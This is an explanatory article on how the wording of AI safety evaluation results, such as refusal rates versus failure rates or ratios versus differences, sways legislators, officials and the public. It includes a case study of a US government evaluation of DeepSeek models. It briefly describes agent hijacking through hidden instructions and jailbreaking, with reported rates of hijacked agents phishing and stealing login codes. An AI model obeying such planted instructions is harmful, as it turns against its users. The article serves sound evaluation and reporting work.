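# Framing effects in reporting AI safety evaluations to decision makers

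## What a framing effect is and what an evaluation result contains

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice that comes from how information is described, not from the information itself. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1980s, mostly with questions about disease, money and consumer goods. AI safety evaluations raise the same issue. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or how well its safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) prevent harmful use. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, which usually produce a long record of trials. Hardly any legislators read that record. Like journalists and the firms that put models into use, they read a sentence or a chart made by someone who had to decide whether to lead with the failures or the successes, and with the rate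 or the comparison.

### The disease problem

Most research on framing descends from a question in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved". Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die". Under Program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose C, the certain option.

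A and C are the same programme: if 200 of 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are also the same gamble, which saves an average of 200 people (a third of 600), as many as the certain option. People may still prefer one option to the other. Some might choose the certain option because they dislike gambling with lives, while others might choose the gamble because they find it intolerable to give up on 400 people. But each attitude should be about equally common in both groups, so the share choosing the certain option should have stayed roughly the same. Instead, it fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so it was not limited to undergraduates.

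Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. A reader who sees the word "saved" may start from 600 deaths and count the survivors as gains. Saving 600 people then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. If the options are described by how many people "die", the reader may instead start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. Because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 for certain. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted, in which the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. On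 that curve, 200 certain survivors are worth about 106 units and a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth about 93, assuming people weigh the probabilities without distortion.

### Kinds of framing

The disease problem is a case of equivalence framing, which describes one fact in two logically equivalent ways. Emphasis framing means choosing which true facts to lead with, so that two accounts differ in content as well as wording. Kühberger takes an example from the political scientist James Druckman, in which one speaker presents government help for the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as a problem of public spending. Both may be right, and a listener can respond differently to them without contradicting herself, because she has heard different reasons. It is much harder to defend different responses to equivalent descriptions in this way.

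*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) set out a typology that later researchers have mostly kept. In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, people choose between a certain option and a gamble. Goal framing contrasts the benefits of doing something with the drawbacks of not doing it. Attribute framing changes how one property of a thing is described, and people then rate the thing. In the usual example, from *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (Levin and Gaeth, 1988), consumers rated ground beef more favorably when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat".

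A headline rate from a safety evaluation is much closer to the beef example than to the disease example. "The model refused 98% of harmful requests" describes one property of one product and involves no gamble. Kühberger points out that prospect theory in its original form does not predict an effect in such cases, because nothing about risk varies. The favoured explanation is that "lean" calls up pleasant associations and "fat" unpleasant ones, which affect the rating. Levin and Gaeth also found that the gap in ratings between the two labels narrowed once people had tasted the meat. Trying out a model before buying it is somewhat like that tasting, and a legislator with a two-page briefing mostly lacks such experience. This is a reason to expect the wording to matter more for legislators than for firms that test the model first, though the beef study is thin evidence for that.

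### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average responses divided by the spread of individual responses. The evidence for framing effects in risky choice is among the strongest in psychology. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, estimated *d* at 0.31, and a 2018 successor that corrected for unpublished null results estimated it at 0.52. A large multi-laboratory replication found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%.

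That is still much smaller than the 1981 effect. Across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of participants chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. The newest large replication, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), found a similar gap. It gave 1,697 American adults four such choices each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices under the usual gain wording and 47.5% under the usual loss wording, a gap of 23.7 points.

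DeKay also tested how the effect depends on what the descriptions leave out, which bears directly on summaries of test results. The classic wording "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean *at least* 200. Earlier, mostly small studies had found that the effect disappears when both parts of each option are stated. In DeKay's sample it shrank but did not disappear: 25.0% gambled when the full description used the language of saving, and 34.9% when it used the language of dying. Selective description had a much larger effect. When participants read only how much the certain option would save and the chance that the gamble would save nothing, they gambled in 11.3% of choices. When they read only how much the certain option would lose and the chance that the gamble would lose nothing, they gambled in 82.3%. DeKay and Dou had found the same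 pattern two years earlier in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (2024). So a good part of what textbooks present as an effect of wording alone comes from what the writer left out.

Evidence on attribute framing is thinner. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) pooled 51 papers and estimated *d* at 0.26 for attribute framing, against 0.44 for risky choice. A later meta-analysis on food, which Kühberger cites, found a strong effect on people's attitudes (0.82) but almost none on their intentions (0.05). For moral judgments, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) pooled 146 experiments and estimated the effect at 0.50, though the estimate fell after adjustment for publication bias.

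The closest analogue to a published failure rate is an experiment with true statistics about American life. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman told people in a national sample either that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care or that 20% live too far away. They varied statistics on drinking water, school completion and debris in fish in the same way. The negative version raised concern by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. Anger rose most, by 0.67 points, and the priority people wanted government to give the problem rose least, by 0.28. Other respondents judged policy proposals described either as increasing the good outcome or as reducing the bad one, and this difference in wording had no effect.

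Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) found the same gap between feeling and action in *Real, but Limited*, which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis and equivalence framing. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects where people heard competing frames. However, one set of experiments on scientific test results suggests that wording can change decisions too. In *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, participants chose between two drugs after reading how often a finding had held up in repeat studies. At a replication rate of 81%, 90% of them favoured one of the drugs under the positive wording and 49% under the negative wording. Whole-number formats such as "4 of 10" did not remove the effect, with shares of 82% and 36%. Presumably people rely on the wording when they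 have little other information. Most participants in this research were students or members of the public, though there are also experiments on politicians and officials.

### The parts of an evaluation result

If framing effects come largely from omission, it helps to know what an evaluation result contains. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into tests of what a model outputs and tests of what people can do with it. It warns that both kinds rely on proxies. Testers can't directly measure whether a chatbot would help someone carry out a biological attack, so they use substitutes, such as whether the model gives correct laboratory information or shortens the time volunteers need to write a plan.

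A full result also includes conditions that a short summary rarely has room for. One is the exact version of the model, since developers often update a model without changing its name. Another is the state of the safeguards. Testers switch the filters off to measure what the model can do, and leave them on to measure what an ordinary user would encounter. A third is elicitation, the effort testers spend on drawing the behaviour out. A low failure rate means much more after weeks of disguised requests, extra tools and retraining than after an afternoon of plain requests.

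The number of trials matters because one failure in 50 and 20 in 1,000 are both 2%, but the larger sample gives a more precise estimate. The metric also matters, because it defines what counts as a failure and what the tester divides by. Attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the harmful result, can refer to single attempts or to attackers who keep trying. If each attempt works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A comparator is whatever a result is measured against, such as an earlier model, a rival, or people with only the internet. CSET's example of a result without a comparator is a test that shows a model can supply a dangerous piece of information, but not how easily a person could find it elsewhere. A threshold is the level at which somebody has committed to act,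 and without it 2% is neither a pass nor a fail. The last part is uncertainty, which includes both chance variation in the trials and doubt about whether the proxy tracks the danger.

### Twenty answers in a thousand

In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a new model, which answers 20 and refuses the rest. Its predecessor answered 10 of 1,000. The five reports below all describe this result accurately, and each is paired with a different result that its wording would also fit.

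| Statement | Another result that fits it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused 98% of requests | 49 refusals in 50 | Trials, predecessor, uncertainty |
| The model answered 2% of requests | 1 answer in 50 | Trials, predecessor, uncertainty |
| It answered twice as many as its predecessor | 600 answers against 300 | Both rates, trials, uncertainty |
| Its rate was one percentage point higher | 51% against 50% | Both rates, trials, uncertainty |
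| It answered 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1% | The same, with a predecessor that answered none | Predecessor |

Only "98% refused" and "2% answered" are equivalent, and even that depends on the scoring. If the tester counts partial answers separately, the two shares no longer add up to 100%, and neither can be calculated from the other. Replacing "98% refused" with "twice as many" is emphasis framing, because the reader learns how the model compares with its predecessor but no longer sees the rate. The ratio (the relative risk) and the absolute difference are not equivalent either, but together they determine both rates, since 2% and 1% are the only pair in which one is double the other and one percentage point higher. The first four statements, even combined, don't show how many requests the tester sent.

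The interval shows roughly how far the observed rate may be from the true one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Here, the true value is the rate at which the model would answer an unlimited number of requests of the same kind. Wilson's method, which suits rates near zero, includes every rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 2%, where the standard error for 1,000 requests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000). The resulting interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the model had answered one request in 50, which is also 2%, the interval would be about 0.4% to 10.5%.

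By the same arithmetic, "twice as many" is less certain than it sounds. The predecessor's interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, which overlaps the new model's. A 95% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −0.1 to 2.2 percentage points, so although the count doubled, the data are barely consistent with no real change. These intervals also assume 1,000 independent requests. If the tester wrote 100 questions and paraphrased each one ten times, the true uncertainty is probably greater.

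How much any of these gaps matters depends on who is reading. A policymaker has to decide whether the result justifies a rule, an inquiry, a limit on government use or nothing yet. The rates and the scale of use matter more for that decision than the ratio does. With a million such requests a month, a real rise from 1% to 2% would mean 10,000 more answers. A journalist has to decide whether there is a story and which figure to put in the headline. "Twice as many" is the obvious choice, but it is also the figure that most needs the others next to it. A deployer, an organisation that puts the model into its own products or work, has to decide whether to adopt this version, keep the old one or add its own filters. If the tester switched the filters off and the deployer will run the model with them on, neither the 2% nor the 98% is the rate its customers will see.

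## Experiments on politicians, officials and the public

Legislators and officials make decisions for a living, often about other people's money and safety, and may have to defend them later. That could make them less prone to framing effects than the students in most experiments, but they could also be more prone. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, mention research suggesting that the personalities of people who run for office, and the environment they work in, amplify ordinary decision-making errors. Several teams have studied the question by giving politicians and officials much the same problems as other people.

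### Politicians and the disease problem

Sheffer and colleagues put the disease problem to 154 members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to 1,557 citizens of the same countries. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report that 41% of the politicians chose the gamble when the options described lives saved, and 80% when they described deaths. Among citizens, the shares were 36% and 71%. The wording therefore moved politicians by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35, a difference well within sampling error given how few politicians took part. Both shifts are larger than the 22 points typical of studies modelled on the disease problem.

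The paper concludes that politicians are "as or more subject" to common errors than other people. For framing, it is safer to conclude only that they are as subject, because the evidence that they are more subject comes from other tasks. In one of these, 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had fallen short of its projected returns. Politicians also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy was described as the status quo. This may matter for AI briefings, which can describe the same decision as leaving a product on the market or as granting it permission to stay there.

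The experiment also varied accountability, or how far participants would have to answer for their choice. Under low accountability 60% of politicians took the gamble, and under high accountability 54% did, which is no clear difference. This comparison covers politicians' overall willingness to gamble and does not show whether accountability narrows the gap between the two wordings. Splitting 154 people four ways leaves fewer than 40 in each group, too few to test that.

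Other experiments have found politicians' choices slightly more rational than the public's. Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, gave Dutch members of parliament some well-known risky choices with real rewards, along with hypothetical political ones. They compared the answers with expected utility theory, under which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. The politicians departed from the theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. Similarly, *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports that politicians show framing effects but choose more rationally than students. However, when Vis and Stolwijk (2022), in *In a league of their own*, compared Dutch local politicians with students, they found little evidence of a difference. These studies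 suggest that politicians are susceptible to framing, and that holding office changes this susceptibility modestly at most.

Linde and Vis also found that votes mattered more than policy as a reference point for politicians. If that carries over to AI, a politician might treat a 2% failure rate as good or bad news depending on who approved the model and when the next election is. The politician's reaction would then depend on this existing frame as well as on whether the evaluator wrote "98% refused" or "2% answered".

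### Officials who prepare the advice

Politicians often depend on officials to turn research into options, so officials' reactions to wording matter too. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, surveyed 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development, then the British government's aid ministry. In their version of the disease problem, 12,000 people were expected to be infected. Staff could recommend a treatment with a certain outcome, described either as saving 4,000 people or as 8,000 people dying, or a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The gamble was recommended by 22% of staff when the options were described in terms of lives saved and by 65% when they were described in terms of deaths. This 43-point difference is not far below the 50 points in the original experiment, and it persisted when the researchers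 controlled for age, gender, salary grade and whether a respondent worked on health.

Some of that difference may have arisen because the problem mentioned 12,000 infections but did not say that infected people would die. Anyone told that 4,000 "will be saved" could therefore assume that many of the others would recover. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the omission should have made staff more willing to gamble under the positive wording, which would have shrunk the effect. DeKay's experiments suggest the opposite, because the effect shrank when the descriptions were complete.

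The survey also included a task closer to reading an evaluation. Staff saw a small table of counts and had to say which conclusion it supported. Some read that the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that the same numbers came from localities that had or had not raised the minimum wage. Reading only the first row or the first column gave the wrong answer, so respondents had to compare proportions across the whole table. In the skin cream version, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% in the minimum wage version.

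People's errors matched their politics. Staff who most wanted incomes to be more equal were about six percentage points less likely than those with neutral views to read the table correctly when it showed a higher minimum wage hurting the poor. Staff at the other extreme were about seven points less likely to read it correctly when it showed the poor gaining. AI evaluations could be misread in the same way if AI becomes a party issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and examines how that kind of agreement breaks down. In 2021, most readers would have treated a table of refusal rates like the skin cream data, but by now their politics may affect how they read it, as with the minimum wage data.

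Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion helps, with 81 DfID staff at a retreat for the department's economists. Participants answered both problems alone in the morning and then in pairs before the afternoon session. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, although some of that could be due to practice. The framing effect did not shrink. The researchers suspect that discussion helps when there is a right answer that one person can show to another, and a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble has no right answer.

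Another possible reason is that both members of each pair had read the same wording, so neither had seen the options described the other way. A committee whose members had read different accounts of the same test might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

These results do not by themselves show how whole departments behave. Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, a presentation of the same research, cautioned that the findings "don't mean that organizations are biased". Organisations have peer review and cost-benefit analysis, which a person filling in an online survey does not. But the 2019 paper is fairly sceptical about those safeguards, pointing out that officials are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and at burying contestable assumptions in footnotes and appendices.

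### Percentages that describe a public service

Most of this evidence concerns gambles, and a headline refusal rate involves no gamble. A hospital experiment in *Citizen (Dis)satisfaction* (Olsen, 2015) is a better match. Olsen showed members of a nationally representative sample of 3,443 Danes either the share of patients satisfied with a hospital service or the share dissatisfied. "90% satisfied" and "10% dissatisfied" are the same fact if the survey has only those two answers. In two experiments, people who saw the dissatisfaction rate judged the service more harshly.

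Olsen found some support for negativity bias, the tendency for bad information to weigh more than good. The dissatisfaction figure lowered evaluations by more than the satisfaction figure raised them. If the same holds for AI, reporting "2% answered" would lower people's opinion of a model by more than reporting "98% refused" would raise it.

People in the Danish sample who had worked at a hospital reacted less to the dissatisfaction rate, as did people who had seen satisfaction rates before. The first group presumably had their own idea of how good the service was, and the second had some sense of what a normal rate looks like.

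Professional experience does not remove the effect, however. In *Are managers susceptible to framing effects?*, Olsen and Van Ryzin (2015) gave 170 American public service professionals performance figures for federal agencies. The professionals rated agencies lower when they read the percentage of "targets not met" than when they read the equivalent percentage of "targets met". Figures for job dissatisfaction and job satisfaction produced the same effect. The difference was smaller for customer satisfaction, and Olsen and Van Ryzin treat it only as a trend. "Targets not met" is about the closest measure in this literature to a failed safety test. The professionals did not necessarily know the agencies they rated, and officials reading about a model are usually in the same position. The experiments on elected politicians described above do not include a comparable test with plain percentages.

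### Emails about AI to state legislators

The largest experiment on how policymakers respond to messages about AI tested emphasis framing. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, 2023). Each of the six versions of the email contained a narrative, expert information or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The competition narrative was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics narrative told the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The expert versions offered more neutral facts and a fact sheet.

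The researchers then tracked whether anyone in an office clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for a webinar on AI for state legislators, or attended it. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%, but the difference between the two was too small for the researchers to conclude that either was more effective. The ethics emails drew as much engagement as the competition emails. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, and so did offices in states with less experience of AI policy.

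Both increases are relative. If 5% of offices had engaged with the background email, a 34% increase would have brought that to 6.7%, or fewer than two extra offices per hundred. If 30% had engaged, the same increase would have meant about ten extra offices per hundred. An invitation to a webinar is also a small request that doesn't commit a legislator to anything.

A click shows that someone in a legislator's office was interested enough in a message to follow its link. That is useful to know, since a test result that nobody opens can't influence anyone. But that person may be an aide, and the click doesn't show what the legislator came to believe or how they later voted. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff call narratives "at least as persuasive" as expert information, which is a stronger claim than clicks can support. The links also differed. The background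 email linked to the think tank's website, and a story or fact sheet may be more inviting than an organisation's home page.

Attendance at the webinar is stronger evidence of interest than a click, because it takes an hour or so, but it still measures attention rather than persuasion. To measure persuasion, the researchers would have had to ask legislators about AI policy afterwards or track what they did with bills.

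Other trials with lawmakers also measure attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each involving thousands of messages to federal and state policymakers who had already shown an interest in the subject. But stories that attract attention may not increase support. In research on public investment in childcare, stories sometimes weakened state legislators' support.

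The content of a message also affects how much attention politicians pay to it. According to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*, Senninger and Seeberg found that statistics and public opinion drew the most interest from elected and aspiring politicians, ahead of news stories and the attention of rival parties. PoliSciData also summarises work by Sevenans and colleagues, who found that politicians in three countries attended more to issues framed around party conflict or political responsibility than to neutral descriptions. Evaluators who want a result to reach legislators therefore have some reason to include a good statistic, and some temptation to assign blame. Reporting uncertainty may reduce attention, since *Salience, scientific uncertainty, and the agenda-setting power of science* (2021) links more reported scientific uncertainty to fewer new bills.

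The finding that ethics and competition did equally well is slightly at odds with a later study of Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, analysed about five million public Twitter messages on AI alongside messages from members of Congress. Public discussion tended to come before congressional attention to AI only when it was about economics, and discussion of ethics had no such influence. The study was observational, so something else, such as a news event, could have influenced both groups. It also covered members' public statements, which may be more calculated than what their offices click on.

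### What articles about AI do to public opinion

Surveys of the public can measure opinions directly, which the emails could not. The results depend a good deal on how much people read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested short messages and pictures. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% among those who read one sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, and 55% among those who read one sentence about its dangers, including the possible end of humanity.

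Longer articles had larger effects. In May 2024, about 3,000 American adults took part in an experiment that used mock news articles of a little over 400 words. One group read about how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education, another read about what could go wrong in each, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Everyone then rated the likely impact of future AI advances on a scale from 1 to 7. The positive article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the negative article lowered it by 0.80.

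The negative article also had a larger effect on ratings of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, lowering them by 0.67, while the positive article raised them by 0.24. Reading about risks increased the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but reading about benefits did not reduce it. The negative article also lowered trust in science and made people more inclined to agree that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

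This fits with Olsen's negativity bias, but the two articles made different claims, so one may also have been more convincing than the other. Each article combined several arguments, so it is impossible to tell which of them had an effect. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They could not filter the control group in the same way because it had no article to read, so the groups were probably less alike than random assignment had made them. Participants answered the questions straight after reading, when any effect should be near its largest.

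The finding that messages about AI's benefits don't affect support for regulation may not hold generally either. In another online experiment, positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and negative messages raised it. In Germany, a news-style article framed around progress increased trust in AI. The messages in these experiments all described AI as a whole. A safety evaluation usually covers one model and one kind of harm, and a reader could be alarmed by it without changing their mind about AI in general.

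### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments gave real decision makers a real model evaluation and randomly varied how it was presented. Schiff and Schiff sent real legislators real information about AI, but their emails contained no test results whose wording could be varied. Olsen and Van Ryzin varied how performance figures were described to professionals, but the figures were about government agencies. More recent work on AI has mostly studied what decision makers want. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists research on how legislative staffers and policy experts in South Korea would like AI to be governed, and a study of the ethical trade-offs that human resources professionals make when they buy AI tools. Those buyers are deployers, a group rarely studied in this field, and an experiment that varied how a vendor's error rate was presented to them would come close to the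 one that is missing.

Such an experiment looks feasible with legislators too. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, studied how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion affect the positions legislators take. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes meeting about 75 members of a southern state legislature. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each member four, chosen at random. He varied whether a legislator received the information at all. An evaluator could use the same design to vary the wording, for instance by leading with the refusal rate in half of the briefings and the failure rate in the other half.

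Until someone does this, any estimate of the effect on legislators is a guess from related cases. Expertise in the thing being measured should help. Hospital workers reacted less to a hospital's dissatisfaction rate, and by analogy a firm that has tested a model on its own data should be less affected by how the developer phrases a percentage. Few legislators have that kind of expertise. General skill at handling policy evidence seems to help much less, judging by the World Bank and DfID staff, many of whom had training in economics.

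A good legislative aide can look up the missing denominator or ask what the previous model scored, but aides respond to wording too. If an aide reads "twice as many harmful answers" and writes a worried memo, the legislator receives the aide's reaction along with the figure, perhaps without the original sentence. Zelizer's work on cues suggests that the wording may also influence members who never read the briefing, because they may follow a colleague who did.

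Framing may affect officials less as they become familiar with evaluation results. The Danes who had already seen satisfaction rates were less affected by the negative version, and officials who see evaluation results every few months could similarly learn what is normal, but only if the results are comparable. If one developer reports attack success on single attempts and another reports success after a hundred attempts, an official can read dozens of reports and still not know whether a 2% success rate is good.

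The effect of accountability on framing is harder to judge. A politician answering a survey faces no consequences, while one who votes on an AI bill may face hostile questions from people who prefer the other description of the same result. Those questions should reduce the framing effect, since Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing effects are small when people hear competing frames, but only if somebody supplies the competing frame. Rival accounts will probably appear within a day of a widely reported test of a famous chatbot, but may never appear for a technical result that reaches a committee in one briefing from one organisation.

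## Twelve times more likely: the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download and run. The main security finding was that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Most of the caveats were in a long technical report, but journalists and politicians could also quote from a short press release.

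### The press release and the report

NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, begins with the finding that DeepSeek lags behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. It then quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said, adding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

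CAISI was more guarded in the full report. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted CAISI's disclaimer that including a model did not imply endorsement or assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". CAISI also described the results as preliminary and the measurements as "known to have methodological limitations". The first disclaimer is probably something of a formality, since anyone who reads a table of scores will rank the models. The other two matter more, but the press release left them out.

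The two security findings in the press release concern different attacks. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read while it works, such as an email, and the agent carries them out. Jailbreaking uses specially worded requests to get past a model's refusal training. For jailbreaking, NIST gave both rates. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and the American models responded to 8%. For hijacking, NIST gave only the ratio, along with a list of what hijacked agents had done in simulation, such as sending phishing emails and running malware.

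Journalists reported some hijacking rates from the full report. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none. These rates are for single attacks and for other DeepSeek models, so they are not the averages behind "12 times". The first pair gives a ratio of about nine, and the second gives no ratio because the American rate is zero.

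The phrase "on average" is also ambiguous. Suppose one attack works on 40% of DeepSeek agents and 2% of American ones, and another works on 40% and 8%. The two ratios are 20 and 5, which average 12.5. But the average rates are 40% and 5%, which give a ratio of 8. CAISI did not specify in the press release which kind of average it used.

### Ratio, difference and number needed to harm

There are three common ways to compare two rates. If *p*₁ is the rate for the model under test and *p*₀ the rate for its comparator, the relative risk is *p*₁/*p*₀ and the absolute difference is *p*₁ − *p*₀. The number needed to harm is 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). In medicine, this is how many people must receive a treatment for one more to be harmed. For AI models, it is how many attacks must target the model under test instead of its comparator for one more to succeed, on average.

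| Result | Rates | Relative risk | Absolute difference | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking, R1-0528 and US models | 94% and 8% | 11.75 | 86 points | 1.2 |
| Theft of login codes, R1 and US models | 37% and 4% | 9.25 | 33 points | 3.0 |
| Invented example | 1.2% and 0.1% | 12 | 1.1 points | 91 |

The jailbreaking result and the invented one have almost the same ratio, but DeepSeek's model answers nearly everything in the first, while both models resist almost every attack in the second. A reader can infer from a ratio of 12 only that the American rate is at most 8.3%, because DeepSeek's rate cannot exceed 100%.

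The ratio also depends on which outcome the writer counts. R1-0528 was 11.75 times as likely as the American models to respond to a jailbreak, and the American models were 15.3 times as likely to refuse one (92% against 6%). In the invented example, the safer model is one-twelfth as likely to fail but 1% more likely to refuse. The absolute difference is the same size either way, so reporting it removes one opportunity for framing, though the writer can still call it a rise in failures or a fall in refusals.

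Repeated attacks shrink the ratio. In earlier guidance on hijacking tests, CAISI recommended testing several attempts and looking at results for each task as well as the aggregate. At the login-code rates, if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once against a DeepSeek agent and a 34% chance against an American one. The ratio falls from nine to three, although both agents are more likely to be hijacked than after a single attempt.

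However, there is a good argument for reporting ratios. Every trial in a hijacking test contains an attack, but very few real emails do. If one email in 100,000 carried an attack, a difference of 33 points would mean about one extra attempted theft per 300,000 emails, while the ratio would still be about nine. A deployer who took the 33 points as a forecast would therefore expect far too many attempted thefts. In medicine, *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk ReductiOn in systematic revieWs*, a study protocol, mentions evidence that relative measures are on average more consistent than absolute ones. A deployer can apply a ratio to new conditions, but needs a base rate from those conditions to estimate the number of incidents.

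A few AI researchers have adopted the medical measures. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. One scaffold, which splits each question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras converts this into a number needed to harm of 14, meaning one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Before collecting data, Gringras also decided to treat effects within two points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. Two other scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which was statistically detectable but within that margin.

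An absolute difference can still hide variation between models and the effects of test format. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8, so a single number needed to harm cannot describe both. Gringras also mentions a model that scored 90% on a bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Changing how the questions were asked and scored cut failures tenfold, from 10% to 1%, which is nearly as large as the DeepSeek ratio.

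### What ratios do to readers

The main evidence on how people react to these formats comes from health care. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, pooled 35 studies. Its example is a drug that cuts the three-year risk of hip fracture from 10% to 5%. This can be reported as a 50% relative reduction, an absolute reduction of five percentage points, or one fracture avoided for every 20 people treated.

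People found treatments more persuasive when they read the relative reduction rather than the absolute one, by 0.66 standard deviations (95% interval 0.51 to 0.81). That is at least as large as the risky-choice framing effects in most meta-analyses. They also perceived the benefit as larger, by 0.41, though that estimate is much less certain (0.03 to 0.79). They understood both formats about equally well (a difference of 0.02). Health professionals reacted much as consumers did, which fits the finding that World Bank and aid officials are also susceptible to framing.

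The primer *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* is more critical of relative formats, concluding that they tend to reduce understanding as well as magnify perceived risk. The disagreement may come from how researchers test understanding, since a person can correctly explain what "50% lower" means without knowing how many fractures that reduction prevents.

In the Cochrane review, people understood the number needed to treat, the beneficial counterpart of the number needed to harm, less well than relative risk reductions (by 0.73 standard deviations) or absolute ones (by 0.42). *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises a study in which 80% of participants agreed that a medication was beneficial whatever its number needed to treat. So Gringras's number needed to harm of 14 is probably more useful to other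 researchers than to legislators in a briefing.

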